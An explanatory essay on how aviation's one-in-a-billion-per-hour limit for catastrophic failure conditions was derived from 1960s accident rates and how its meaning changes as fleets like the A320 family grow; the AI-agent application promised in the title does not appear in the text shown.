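# Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures: how it was derived from accident rates and fleet exposure, and what the same derivation gives for fleets of AI agents

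## What the one-in-a-billion limit says and where it applies

A large passenger aircraft depends on systems whose failure could destroy it, such as the flight controls, the electrical supply and the thrust reversers. Regulators in the United States and Europe approve the aircraft only if each such failure is "extremely improbable", which their guidance quantifies as an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Manufacturers check the design against this limit by calculation before the aircraft carries its first passengers. The limit applies separately to each failure condition that could bring the aircraft down, not to the chance that a flight crashes.

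### How a design gets its certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety rules for large aircraft in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The current text is in *Airworthiness Standards* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. Part 25 covers "transport category" airplanes. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes*, an airplane with more than one engine must belong to this category if it has more than 19 seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds (about 8,600 kilograms). This includes airliners and larger business jets. Small private aircraft and helicopters come under other rules.

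A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the process in seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies. The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet, and adds special conditions where needed. Next, the manufacturer writes certification plans that state whether it will show compliance with each regulation by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA audits the factory, checks that the prototypes match the design, and oversees the flight tests, while the manufacturer submits its engineering data and safety assessments. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate and then a production certificate for the factory.

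The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has run a parallel certification process for the EU since 2003. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes the four steps. A manufacturer that wants approval in both the US and the EU has to satisfy both agencies, so they keep their rules on system failures similar.

The certificate covers a design, and all aircraft built to that design are one type. The safety calculation is therefore a prediction about the type, which engineers make largely on paper before the fleet exists.

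### Failures and failure conditions

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that explains how to comply with the rule on system failures, defines a failure as any occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. A pump stopping, a wire breaking and a sensor sending a wrong reading are all failures. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft, its occupants or people nearby that one or more failures cause or contribute to. For example, loss of all pitch control is a failure condition that many different combinations of failures could produce.

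The limit applies to the failure condition as a whole, so an analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of failures that could cause it. If ten separate combinations could each cause a loss of pitch control with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the total would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the design would exceed the limit by a factor of ten.

Engineers find the failure conditions by going through the aircraft's functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped or worked incorrectly, given the phase of flight, the weather and outside events such as a bird strike. This produces a shorter list than going through the parts would. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft down near the ground. The system's software may be complicated, but its only failure conditions are false alerts, misleading information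 and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

A catastrophic failure condition is one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Any condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" also counts as catastrophic unless more specific guidance classifies it differently. Catastrophic is the worst of five severity classes, and the milder classes have looser limits or none.

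### Three demands, one of them with a number

The law itself is section 25.1309 of Part 25, which the FAA rewrote in August 2024 with effect from 26 September of that year. As the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets it out, the section makes three demands that bear on catastrophic failure conditions:

1. No single failure may cause one.
2. Each one must be extremely improbable.
3. The manufacturer must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and otherwise keep short the time for which they can stay hidden.

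The ban on single failures does not depend on any probability. A design is normally unacceptable if the failure of one part would destroy the aircraft, even if that part fails only once in a trillion hours, a thousand times less often than the limit allows. The FAA's circular also treats as a single failure any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Two hydraulic pumps that can both stop because they share a power supply would count as one failure. The circular makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, but it forbids using probability calculations to argue the case. The FAA put the ban explicitly into the section only in 2024, though manufacturers were already designing to it.

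A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as the failure of a backup system. It is significant if, combined with a further failure or event, it would be catastrophic or nearly so. The rule covers significant latent failures separately because the one-in-a-billion figure is an average. A fleet could meet that average even if a few aircraft flew with a failed backup and had a far higher risk on those flights.

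The number 10⁻⁹ does not appear in section 25.1309. The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and defines that phrase in words. The number comes from Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, dated 30 August 2024, which replaced a 1988 version. The FAA states there that the circular is guidance without the force of law, and that a manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance. Meeting the number provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. For a very simple and conventional installation, engineers may rely on redundancy and a good service record without calculating any probability. This option is much more limited for complicated systems, for which the FAA usually expects both judgment and calculation.

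### A fleet's lifetime and a single hour

Legally, an extremely improbable failure condition is one that nobody expects to happen "during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type". The online edition of the regulations still had this wording on 4 June 2026. The FAA traces the term "extremely improbable", through its predecessor "extremely remote", to a 1945 regulation, but the agency did not assign probabilities to system failures until its 1982 guidance.

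The limit's wording covers every hour that all aircraft of a type will ever fly, but its number is a probability per flight hour. The circular connects the two by defining the average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers predict the failure condition will occur in the operating life of the whole type, divided by the total hours the type will fly. In practice, engineers usually work out the probability for one average flight and divide by that flight's length. For example, a failure condition with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ on an average flight of two and a half hours has an average probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour.

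Some failure conditions matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. For these, the FAA has the engineer divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's real length, so that long flights don't make a design look safer. Suppose a landing fault has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight on an aircraft that typically flies for ten hours. Dividing by one hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is over the limit, whereas averaging over the whole flight would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is under it.

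The limit is also approximate. Because data on component failure rates are rarely precise, the guidance sets the limit at "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ and allows calculated values up to three times as high.

Turning the circular's definition around gives the first of two formulas that connect a rate with a fleet:

expected events = rate × exposure

Exposure here means the total flight hours of all the aircraft in the fleet. The second formula gives the chance of seeing at least one event:

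chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−rate × exposure)

If the chance of the event in one hour is *r*, the chance of getting through that hour without it is 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through *T* hours without it is (1 − *r*) raised to the power *T*, which is very nearly e^(−*rT*) when *r* is small. The chance that the event happens at least once is therefore very nearly 1 − e^(−*rT*). This assumes that the rate stays constant and that one hour's outcome doesn't affect another's. The formula for the expected number of events doesn't need the second assumption, because the average count stays the same even if events tend to cluster.

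Here is the arithmetic for one failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The fleet exposures are illustrative round numbers.

| Fleet exposure (flight hours) | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ (ten million) | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10⁸ (a hundred million) | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁹ (a billion) | 1 | 63% |

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would take four years to fly ten million hours and 400 years to fly a billion.

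The two results in the first row are nearly equal, and they stay close as long as the product of rate and exposure is small. They differ at a billion hours, where the fleet averages one event but has a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more.

The table also shows that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour satisfies the verbal definition only if the aircraft type's lifetime exposure stays well below a billion hours, which the rate itself does not guarantee. At ten million hours, a failure condition has a 1% chance of ever appearing and is fairly described as one that nobody anticipates. At a billion hours, the same rate makes the failure more likely than not.

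The FAA says "extremely improbable" was meant to describe something so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen on any transport aircraft the standard covers. But the agency certifies one type at a time, so it asks each manufacturer only about its own. If, for illustration, each of 20 types had a 1% chance of suffering a particular failure condition in its lifetime, the chance that at least one of them suffered it would be about 18%.

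### Why the limit is not an accident rate

The limit applies separately to each of an aircraft's many catastrophic failure conditions. A design with 50 of them, each at exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, meets the limit, but their combined probability is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in eight million for a flight of two and a half hours. British regulators first arrived at the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing an accident rate among such conditions while certifying Concorde. The FAA states that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

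Section 25.1309(b), the paragraph that contains the requirement, also excludes large classes of accident. It covers equipment and systems, including those on which the aircraft's strength or handling depends, but not the strength of the wings and fuselage or the aircraft's natural handling. For example, it applies to the device that warns of a stall but not to the way the aircraft stalls. Other sections cover engine parts that burst out of their casing, propeller debris and jammed flight controls.

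The FAA grants some of the exemptions because it thinks a probability cannot be calculated. Emergency lighting and certain escape equipment are exempt because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to estimate how likely the equipment is to be needed. For such equipment, the FAA instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

Pilot error is the largest omission. The circular requires manufacturers to consider crew errors and design against them, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to those errors. If a warning is easy to recognize and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly. If a crew flies an undamaged aircraft into a mountain, the crash counts as an accident but does not change the probabilities that the manufacturer calculated for its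 failure conditions. The assessment also excludes deliberate acts such as sabotage.

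## How the number was derived from an accident rate

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the airliner crash rate. They estimated how often aircraft systems caused severe accidents, decided that a new design should do no worse, and divided that rate equally among an assumed hundred failure conditions. The FAA gives this history in an appendix to its 2024 circular, and EASA gives nearly the same reasoning in its guidance on system failures.

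### The calculation

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Aircraft systems caused about 10% of those accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. In a new design, all the catastrophic system failures together should be no more likely than that, so the total allowed is 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. A large aircraft has about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. Each gets a hundredth of the total, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

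In one line:

limit for each failure condition = accident rate × share due to systems ÷ number of failure conditions

= 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 10⁻⁷ in the third step is a risk budget, the total accident probability that a regulator allows and then divides among failure conditions. The division works because the probabilities are so small. The chance that at least one of a hundred rare events happens in an hour is very nearly the sum of their separate chances, so a hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ each add up to almost exactly 10⁻⁷. The sum counts every catastrophic failure condition as an accident, although a crew might sometimes save the aircraft.

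### What each step rests on

The accident rate came from records, but only to the nearest power of ten. The FAA describes it as "on the order of" one per million hours, and any rate between about 0.3 and 3 per million would round to the same figure. The aviation magazine Vertical points out that 100 years is about 876,000 hours. At one accident per million hours, someone who spent 100 years in the air could expect roughly one severe accident.

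The 10% share mixes data with judgment. According to the FAA, the British authority "roughly estimated" it. Bond's *Aircraft system safety* (2006), a doctoral thesis on how the industry tracks system failures in service, presents it as a finding from the regulator's accident statistics. Bond cites later counts on both sides of 10%. Safety organizations generally attributed about 20% of fatal accidents to system failures and 80% to human factors. A study of accidents from 1985 to 2004 examined 728 that might not have happened without one particular cause, which was design in 47 of them (6.5%). These counts measure different things, and their categories overlap, since a poor design can lead a mechanic into a mistake. A 20% share would give a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ by the same calculation.

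The third step is a policy decision, because the rate at which systems have destroyed aircraft, as shown in accident records, doesn't determine what rate a regulator should accept. EASA's guidance says only that it "seems reasonable" not to allow such accidents a higher probability in new designs than they already had. A regulator who wanted to halve the risk would have started with a budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and ended with a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

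The hundred failure conditions are the weakest input. The 2007 edition of EASA's guidance says that the number was assumed "arbitrarily", and the FAA calls the hundred conditions "theoretical". The FAA also says the British authority assumed no more than a hundred conditions, whereas EASA's text says "about one hundred". If a hundred is a maximum, any design that meets the limit for every condition stays within the budget, but if it is a typical figure, some designs will exceed the budget. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the budget.

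In practice, many conditions have calculated probabilities well below the limit. Bond reproduces part of an analysis by the equipment maker Goodrich of an aircraft's electrical system, in which the probability of losing all four direct-current supplies was 5.34 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, about a nineteenth of the limit. A few hundred conditions with similar margins would still fit within the budget, but the rule doesn't require anyone to add up their probabilities.

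The equal split is also a convenience. Some failure conditions are much easier to prevent than others, and a designer free to divide the budget would give the difficult ones a larger share.

There is also some doubt about the original order of the reasoning. In *Systematic Safety* (1982), a book from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, E. Lloyd and W. Tye start with 10⁻⁹ for each condition, suppose that an aircraft has "as many as 100", and multiply to get a total of 10⁻⁷, which they then apply to a fleet. The passage appears in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Here the hundred is used to check a limit that already exists. The regulators may have divided a budget to get 10⁻⁹, or they may have started with a figure of about that size and checked that the total was acceptable. The arithmetic is the same either way, which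 would explain why nobody tried to count the conditions more carefully.

### Automatic landing

Automatic landing systems were the first aircraft systems in Britain to get a numerical safety target. Until the 1950s, as Vertical recounts, most systems were simple and self-contained, and regulators could write rules about particular parts. One early code required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Such rules work when regulators know what the design will look like and what tends to go wrong with it. But an automatic landing system had many interconnected parts and little service history, and it was meant to land aircraft in fog too thick for the pilots to see the runway in time.

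In the late 1950s, according to Bond, the British companies developing automatic landing systems asked their regulator how reliable the systems had to be. The regulator had years of statistics on landing accidents and answered with one of the first probability requirements in aviation. Lumsden, who worked at the government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit from 1966 to 1974, writes in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing had to be less than one in ten million.

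The requirement affected the design of the equipment. Elliott Brothers, which built the autopilots for the Vickers VC10 airliner, fitted two, each with its own monitoring. If the monitor found a fault in the autopilot flying the aircraft, the other took over, so each needed only a reliability that engineers could achieve in practice. Elliott also kept the two electrically separate so that a single fault would be less likely to disable both.

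The original documents date from 1960 and 1961. The first is a paper on the reliability needed for automatic landing, which Howard and a colleague wrote for a committee of the Air Registration Board in March 1960 (listed in Howard, 1992, *Breaking through the 106 barrier*). The second is the Board's airworthiness requirements for automatic landing, dated November 1961 (listed in Tait, 1994, *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*). *Autolanding and Safety* (Mayes, 1968) reports that years later these requirements were still technical notes and working drafts, not part of the formal code, because the Board was reluctant to lay down arbitrary rules for something so new.

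The figure of one in ten million per landing comes from Lumsden's history, published in 2022. Bond instead gives 10⁻⁷ per flying hour. A risk of 10⁻⁷ per landing, averaged over a flight of two and a half hours, is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, so the two figures match only under the FAA's later convention of dividing a landing risk by one hour.

### Concorde and the British requirements

The derivation dates from the 1960s, when the Air Registration Board was responsible for approving British aircraft. The FAA attributes it to the "British Civil Aviation Authority", which only took over from the Board in 1972. In *The Safety and Reliability of Complex Systems*, Lloyd, a member of the Board's staff, describes the new approach as the Board's own and says it was meant for complex systems such as those in automatic landing and supersonic aircraft. The French authorities also had a part in it, since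 Britain and France developed Concorde jointly and wrote its safety standards together.

According to the FAA, Concorde's regulators limited the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to 10⁻⁷ per hour but did not divide this budget among individual conditions. They set no individual limits because the design was supposed to survive any single failure, however rare, and a numerical limit for each condition might have suggested that a sufficiently unlikely single failure was acceptable.

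*Advanced Control Technology and Airworthiness Flying Qualities Requirements*, a 1976 NASA paper by Snyder, quotes the Concorde standard but differs from the FAA on its scope. In Snyder's quotation, the total covers catastrophic effects from "all airworthiness causes", which would include poor handling as well as failed equipment. If so, system failures could account for only part of the total. The standard also required, in words rather than numbers, that any failure or combination of failures leading to a catastrophe be extremely improbable. Its stated aim was to make supersonic airliners as safe as the subsonic ones entering service at the same time, the same policy as in the third step of the derivation.

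The total was difficult to use because engineers had to find every catastrophic failure condition on the aircraft, calculate a probability for each and add them up. They couldn't tell whether any one system was acceptable until all of them were finished. The FAA says that during Concorde's certification the British authority found this "onerous and somewhat impractical". The authority therefore assumed a hundred conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. The resulting limit of 10⁻⁹ for each condition entered the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national code for all aircraft. The team designing the flight controls could then check its work without waiting for the team designing the electrical supply.

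Bond's thesis places the division earlier. It says the hundred conditions were already an assumption in Concorde's early design, and that 10⁻⁹ was an aim for the designers before it was a general requirement. Both accounts could be true, since a manufacturer can work to a figure before a regulator publishes it. The dates in Tait's list don't settle the matter, because the general method and the Concorde standard took shape at almost the same time. The Board issued a proposed method for assessing aircraft systems in January 1969, the first Concorde standard followed in July, and the relevant part of the British requirements reached its tenth issue in November 1971.

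The derivation keeps the total risk from systems at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the level regulators believed existing aircraft already had. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each of a hundred failure conditions, so Bond's account is misleading when it describes the move from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ as a hundredfold improvement in safety.

The FAA says the limit applied from the start only to "statistically controllable" failure conditions, such as those that arise when several parts with known failure rates happen to fail on the same flight. It did not apply to a single failure that could destroy the aircraft. Bond reports that the reliability group at Concorde's manufacturer nevertheless learned to beware of becoming "probability happy", meaning so absorbed in failure probabilities that they almost shut out engineering judgment. Adjusting numbers to reach a target could hide more basic questions about how the systems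 performed and interacted.

### Adoption in the United States

The FAA adopted the terms "improbable" and "extremely improbable" before it published any numbers for them. In 1970 it changed Part 25 to require manufacturers to consider combinations of failures, and it used these terms to say which were acceptable. Snyder traces some of these changes to draft rules for an American supersonic airliner. The Concorde standard had a mixed reception in the US, where people in the industry doubted that its extensive use of probabilities would be practical. Even so, Snyder's 1976 paper places the FAA's terms on a scale of frequency per flight hour, so the agency was already interpreting them numerically.

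Bond says the teams behind the Boeing 747, the Douglas DC-10 and the Airbus A300 also began to use methods similar to Concorde's.

The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first version of the advisory circular, put 10⁻⁹ into American guidance. The FAA offered its numerical ranges as "a common point of reference" for manufacturers who chose to calculate probabilities, and hoped they would reduce disagreement about what the probability terms meant. It also let the ranges overlap, because estimates of such probabilities are inexact. The FAA and the European authorities aligned their requirements in the 1980s, and the second and third versions of the circular (1988 and 2024) kept the same values.

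The 1982 circular says that the ranges "represent goals", while the 2024 circular says that they are not accident-rate goals. The two statements are compatible, because the 1982 goal was for a single failure condition. But the 2024 statement does separate the number from the accident rate it was derived from. The British regulators started with an accident rate and set a total for system failures that was meant to hold the systems' part of that rate steady. The FAA still limits each failure condition to a hundredth of that total, but does not promise that the total will be met.

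The FAA's reason for keeping the number has also changed. In 2024 it said that aircraft designed under this guidance had proved acceptably safe in service. It did not argue that the accident rate of the 1960s was still correct or that aircraft still had about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The service record is better evidence than an arbitrary assumption, but it supports the whole method and not the number alone, because the same aircraft also had to survive any single failure and experienced engineers reviewed their designs. We can't tell from their record whether a limit of 10⁻⁸ would have worked as well.

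### Different inputs, different limits

Vertical gives another version of the derivation, starting from about four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. Systems again cause 10% of these, or four accidents per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new aircraft should be safer than existing ones, so they set the budget at one per ten million hours. Dividing by a hundred gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, as before.

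The two versions reach the same limit with different policies. In the FAA's version, new aircraft only have to match the existing record, while in Vertical's they have to improve on it by a factor of four. If the regulators had started from Vertical's accident rate and only required new aircraft to match it, the limit would have been 4 × 10⁻⁹. Accident figures from the 1970s can't have been the source of a 1969 standard, though they may have helped justify the later European rules for large aircraft in general.

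Different inputs give small airplanes a looser limit. Their accident rate is higher and their systems are simpler. The FAA's circular for them, AC 23.1309-1E, assumes about ten catastrophic failure conditions. For the lightest class, the limit for each condition is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Multiplying by ten gives a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for all systems together. If systems cause a tenth of accidents here too, the derivation starts from a rate of one accident per 10,000 flight hours.

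The table compares these cases with two illustrative changes to the airliner calculation. All rates are per flight hour.

| Case | Accident rate | Systems' share | Risk budget | Failure conditions | Limit for each | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft, FAA's account | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10⁻⁹ | Historical |
| Large aircraft, Vertical's account | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 10⁻⁷, reduced from 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10⁻⁹ | Historical |
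| Lightest small airplanes | 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 10⁻⁶ | Last two figures from the FAA, the rest worked back from them |
| Large aircraft, higher systems' share | 10⁻⁶ | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Illustrative |
| Large aircraft, more failure conditions | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Illustrative |

The limit for the lightest airplanes is a thousand times looser than the one for airliners. On these figures, a factor of 100 comes from the worse accident rate and a factor of 10 from the smaller number of failure conditions. Only the factor of 100 means more risk for the people on board, because the factor of 10 comes from dividing the budget into fewer, larger shares. If an owner filled a light airplane with complex electronics, it could have well over ten catastrophic failure conditions, and their combined probability could then exceed the budget even if each one met its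 limit.

Vertical reports that EASA, by contrast, plans to apply the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. Air taxis are small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Deriving a new limit would have required an accident rate, and no fleet of these aircraft had flown enough to provide one. The airliner limit may also be stricter overall for an air taxi, because it applies to each catastrophic failure condition and an air taxi may have fewer of them. If an air taxi had only ten, an illustrative assumption, the combined limit for its systems would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of what British regulators allowed for Concorde.

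## What a fixed rate means as the fleet grows

The British derivation did not use fleet size, but the legal definition of "extremely improbable" covers a fleet's whole operating life. Judging whether 10⁻⁹ per hour meets that definition requires assuming how many aircraft there will be and how long they will fly. In 1982 two British engineers assumed a hundred aircraft. The largest fleets have since grown to more than a hundred times that size, and the limit has not changed.

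### A hundred aircraft for 33 years

Lloyd and Tye did the calculation in *Systematic Safety*, which Peter Ladkin, a retired professor at Bielefeld, quotes in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*. They wanted catastrophic system failures to "virtually never" occur in the life of a fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 300,000 hours a year. If all the catastrophic failure conditions together have a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the fleet averages 0.03 events a year, or one in "30 odd years", which Lloyd and Tye thought close to "virtually never".

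In 33 years such a fleet flies 9.9 million hours, or about 10⁷. That gives an expected total of about one catastrophic system failure over the fleet's life and, by the formula given earlier, a 63% chance of at least one. "Virtually never" describes a single failure condition at the limit much better than it describes this total. Such a condition has a 1% chance of ever occurring in the fleet, and that is the figure to compare with the legal definition.

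In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), the computer scientist John Rushby uses the same numbers to explain the 10⁻⁹ requirement. He starts with the 10⁷ hours that 100 aircraft fly in 33 years and supposes that engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, a hundred in all. If the fleet is to have no more than about one such failure in its life, their combined rate can be at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Rushby cites the page of *Systematic Safety* where Lloyd and Tye made their calculation, but they started with 10⁻⁹ and used the fleet to check that the result was acceptable.

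Rushby's version helps explain the number, but it isn't how regulators derived it. They got their 10⁻⁷ from the accident record of the 1960s, whereas Rushby's 10⁻⁷ is one divided by the lifetime hours of a medium-sized fleet. The two quantities are unrelated and matched by coincidence, because of how many aircraft of one type airlines flew at the time. When fleets grew, the derivation from accident rates was unaffected, but Rushby's calculation no longer gave the same answer.

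### The same calculation for the Airbus A320

The A320 family of short- and medium-range airliners shows how far fleets have grown. Airbus had delivered 12,472 of them by early 2026 and had orders for another 7,163. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) put the gap between the A320 and Boeing 737 families at 20 aircraft. Airbus delivered 621 aircraft of all models in the first ten months of 2026 (Orient Aviation, *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October*, 2026).

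Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 78.3 million flight hours in 2025 for a world fleet of 30,660 large jets. That is about 2,550 hours per jet, or seven hours a day. The fleet total includes jets in temporary storage, so the average for jets in service is higher, and Lloyd and Tye's 3,000 hours a year is still reasonable.

The table repeats their calculation for larger fleets. The figures assume a 25-year working life and that the whole A320 family can be treated as one type, although its newer and older versions differ in their engines and some systems. The last column gives the limit that would keep the chance of seeing any one failure condition at 1%, as it was for the fleet of a hundred.

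| Fleet | Lifetime flight hours | Expected events, one condition at 10⁻⁹ | Chance of at least one | Expected events, a hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ | Limit for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd and Tye: 100 aircraft × 3,000 hours × 33 years | 10⁷ | 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Illustrative: 10,000 × 3,000 × 25 | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 0.75 | 53% | 75 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A320s delivered by early 2026: 12,472 × 2,550 × 25 | 8.0 × 10⁸ | 0.80 | 55% | 80 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
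| A320s delivered and on order: 19,635 × 2,550 × 25 | 1.25 × 10⁹ | 1.25 | 71% | 125 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

In a fleet of this size, a failure condition exactly at the limit is more likely than not to occur, so a design could meet the numerical limit and still violate the regulation. For the limit to mean what 10⁻⁹ meant for a hundred aircraft, it would have to be about 75 to 125 times stricter.

Smaller fleets have changed much less. Ladkin counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service in 2024. If each flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they would total about 84 million hours, and a failure condition at the limit would have an 8% chance of occurring in that time. In a much larger fleet, the same rate can mean that the condition will probably occur once.

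### Is the limit too permissive?

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked mostly on cars, argues in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* that 10⁻⁹ is a legacy number not closely tied to current aircraft. Fleets are larger now, each aircraft may fly more hours over more years, and there may be more equipment that can fail catastrophically. If the aim is for no aircraft of a type ever to have such a failure, he thinks the limit might easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive. He was guessing, but the A320 figures fall at the top of his range or just beyond it.

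Derek Jones, a software engineer, had started that part of the discussion by applying the limit to all the world's airliners. He assumed 25,000 aircraft flying five hours a day. If every aircraft has a failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, that gives about one event every 22 years. With Boeing's figure for hours flown in 2025, it would be one every 13 years. Koopman replied that the limit applies to one type, not the world fleet. Jones answered that the worldwide count stays the same, because the expected events for each type add up to the same total. He is right about the arithmetic, though the FAA asks each manufacturer only about its own type.

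These calculations all assume failure conditions exactly at the limit, but most are probably below it. Calculated probabilities are often far lower, as in the Goodrich analysis of an electrical system, and the accident record is much better than it would be if every aircraft had a hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹.

The A320 family's record gives a rough test. Boeing counts 33 hull losses (aircraft that were total losses) in the family up to the end of 2025, 15 of them in fatal accidents. Dividing the older models' hull losses by their hull-loss rate gives about 190 million flights. At two hours each, plus the 44 million hours that Airbus reports for the newer A320neo, the family has flown somewhat over 400 million hours. A hundred failure conditions, each occurring at the limit, would have produced about 40 catastrophic system failures in that time. The 15 fatal hull losses are less than half that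 number, and they include accidents from all causes, including pilot error.

The world fleet gives a larger sample. Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets from 2016 to 2025. Its regional counts and rates imply about 290 million departures in that decade, or roughly 650 million flight hours at a little over two hours a flight. The fatal accident rate from all causes was therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, half the 10⁻⁷ that British regulators once allowed for system failures alone. At that limit, system failures would have caused about 65 fatal accidents in the decade. Boeing's tables list five in the two categories for failures of systems, components and engines.

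Five is probably too low, but none of the possible corrections brings it near 65. The count excludes Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in 2018 after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down, because Boeing puts that accident in a different category. It also excludes Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board in 2025, because investigators had not yet determined a cause. Counting both would make seven. Chance also matters with so few events, and a count of five is consistent with a long-run average of about two to twelve per decade. The count could also be too high, because some of the five may involve structural or engine failures that section 25.1309 doesn't cover.

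The record doesn't show why the count is so low. Aircraft may have fewer than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, the conditions may be much less likely than the limit allows, or crews may save some aircraft that the analysis counts as lost. The record also doesn't show that these margins will last, since no rule requires a manufacturer to do better than the limit.

A stricter limit might not help much, for a reason Koopman himself gives. Once the calculated probabilities are low enough, most of the remaining risk comes from failure conditions that nobody anticipated in the design. Cutting the limit to 10⁻¹¹ would make engineers do more work on the conditions they already know about but wouldn't address the unanticipated ones. Koopman also says the industry seems to have done pretty well when companies don't game the safety system.

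Another way to update the limit is to repeat the original derivation with current accident figures. The all-cause rate is now about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and systems account for 5 of the 31 fatal accidents, or 16%, not far from the 10% that the British assumed. If new aircraft must do no worse than existing ones, the budget for systems is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The new limit would be a hundredth of that, 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which is around 13 times stricter than the present one. But a regulator who followed this rule consistently would have to tighten the limit every time the record improved, even if no one thought the existing risk was too high.

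### A constant rate or a constant number of accidents

Passengers have reason to care about the rate, because the risk on a particular flight is the same however many other aircraft are flying. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* defends the limit on these grounds, taking deaths per passenger-mile as the basic measure of risk in transport. If a catastrophic failure kills everyone on board, the number of passengers cancels out, leaving catastrophic failures per mile flown. Large airliners cruise at roughly the same speed, so a probability per hour is an adequate substitute. On this view, the ten million hours are a benchmark common to every type, and the limit means that each failure condition has less than a 1% chance of occurring in that time. A type that flies a hundred times as far can have a hundred times as many accidents without any passenger being less safe.

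The public and the airlines also notice the number of crashes, which became a problem in the early 1990s because the accident rate had stopped falling while traffic kept growing. Flight Safety Foundation figures from 1992 put the rate at about 1.5 hull losses per million flights, roughly level for 15 years. Howard argued in the same year that a growing world fleet would need significant improvements if the number of accidents was to come down. TIME's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reported a Boeing forecast of 20 to 25 fatal hull losses a year by 2005, or one every two to three weeks, against an average of about 13 a year in the 1980s. The March 1991 Los Angeles Times editorial *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* said the industry knew it could not survive such a record, even with the accident rate still falling.

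The best-known version of the forecast is in the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997). The commission cited a Boeing projection that, unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world "almost weekly" by 2015. It recommended a national goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. After a cut that large, traffic could grow fivefold before the yearly number of fatal accidents returned to its original level.

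The projection's arithmetic was sound. At 1.5 hull losses per million flights, the 33.1 million departures that Boeing counts for 2025 would have produced about 50 hull losses, almost one a week. There were six, because the rate was far lower by the time traffic reached the projected level, perhaps later than 2015.

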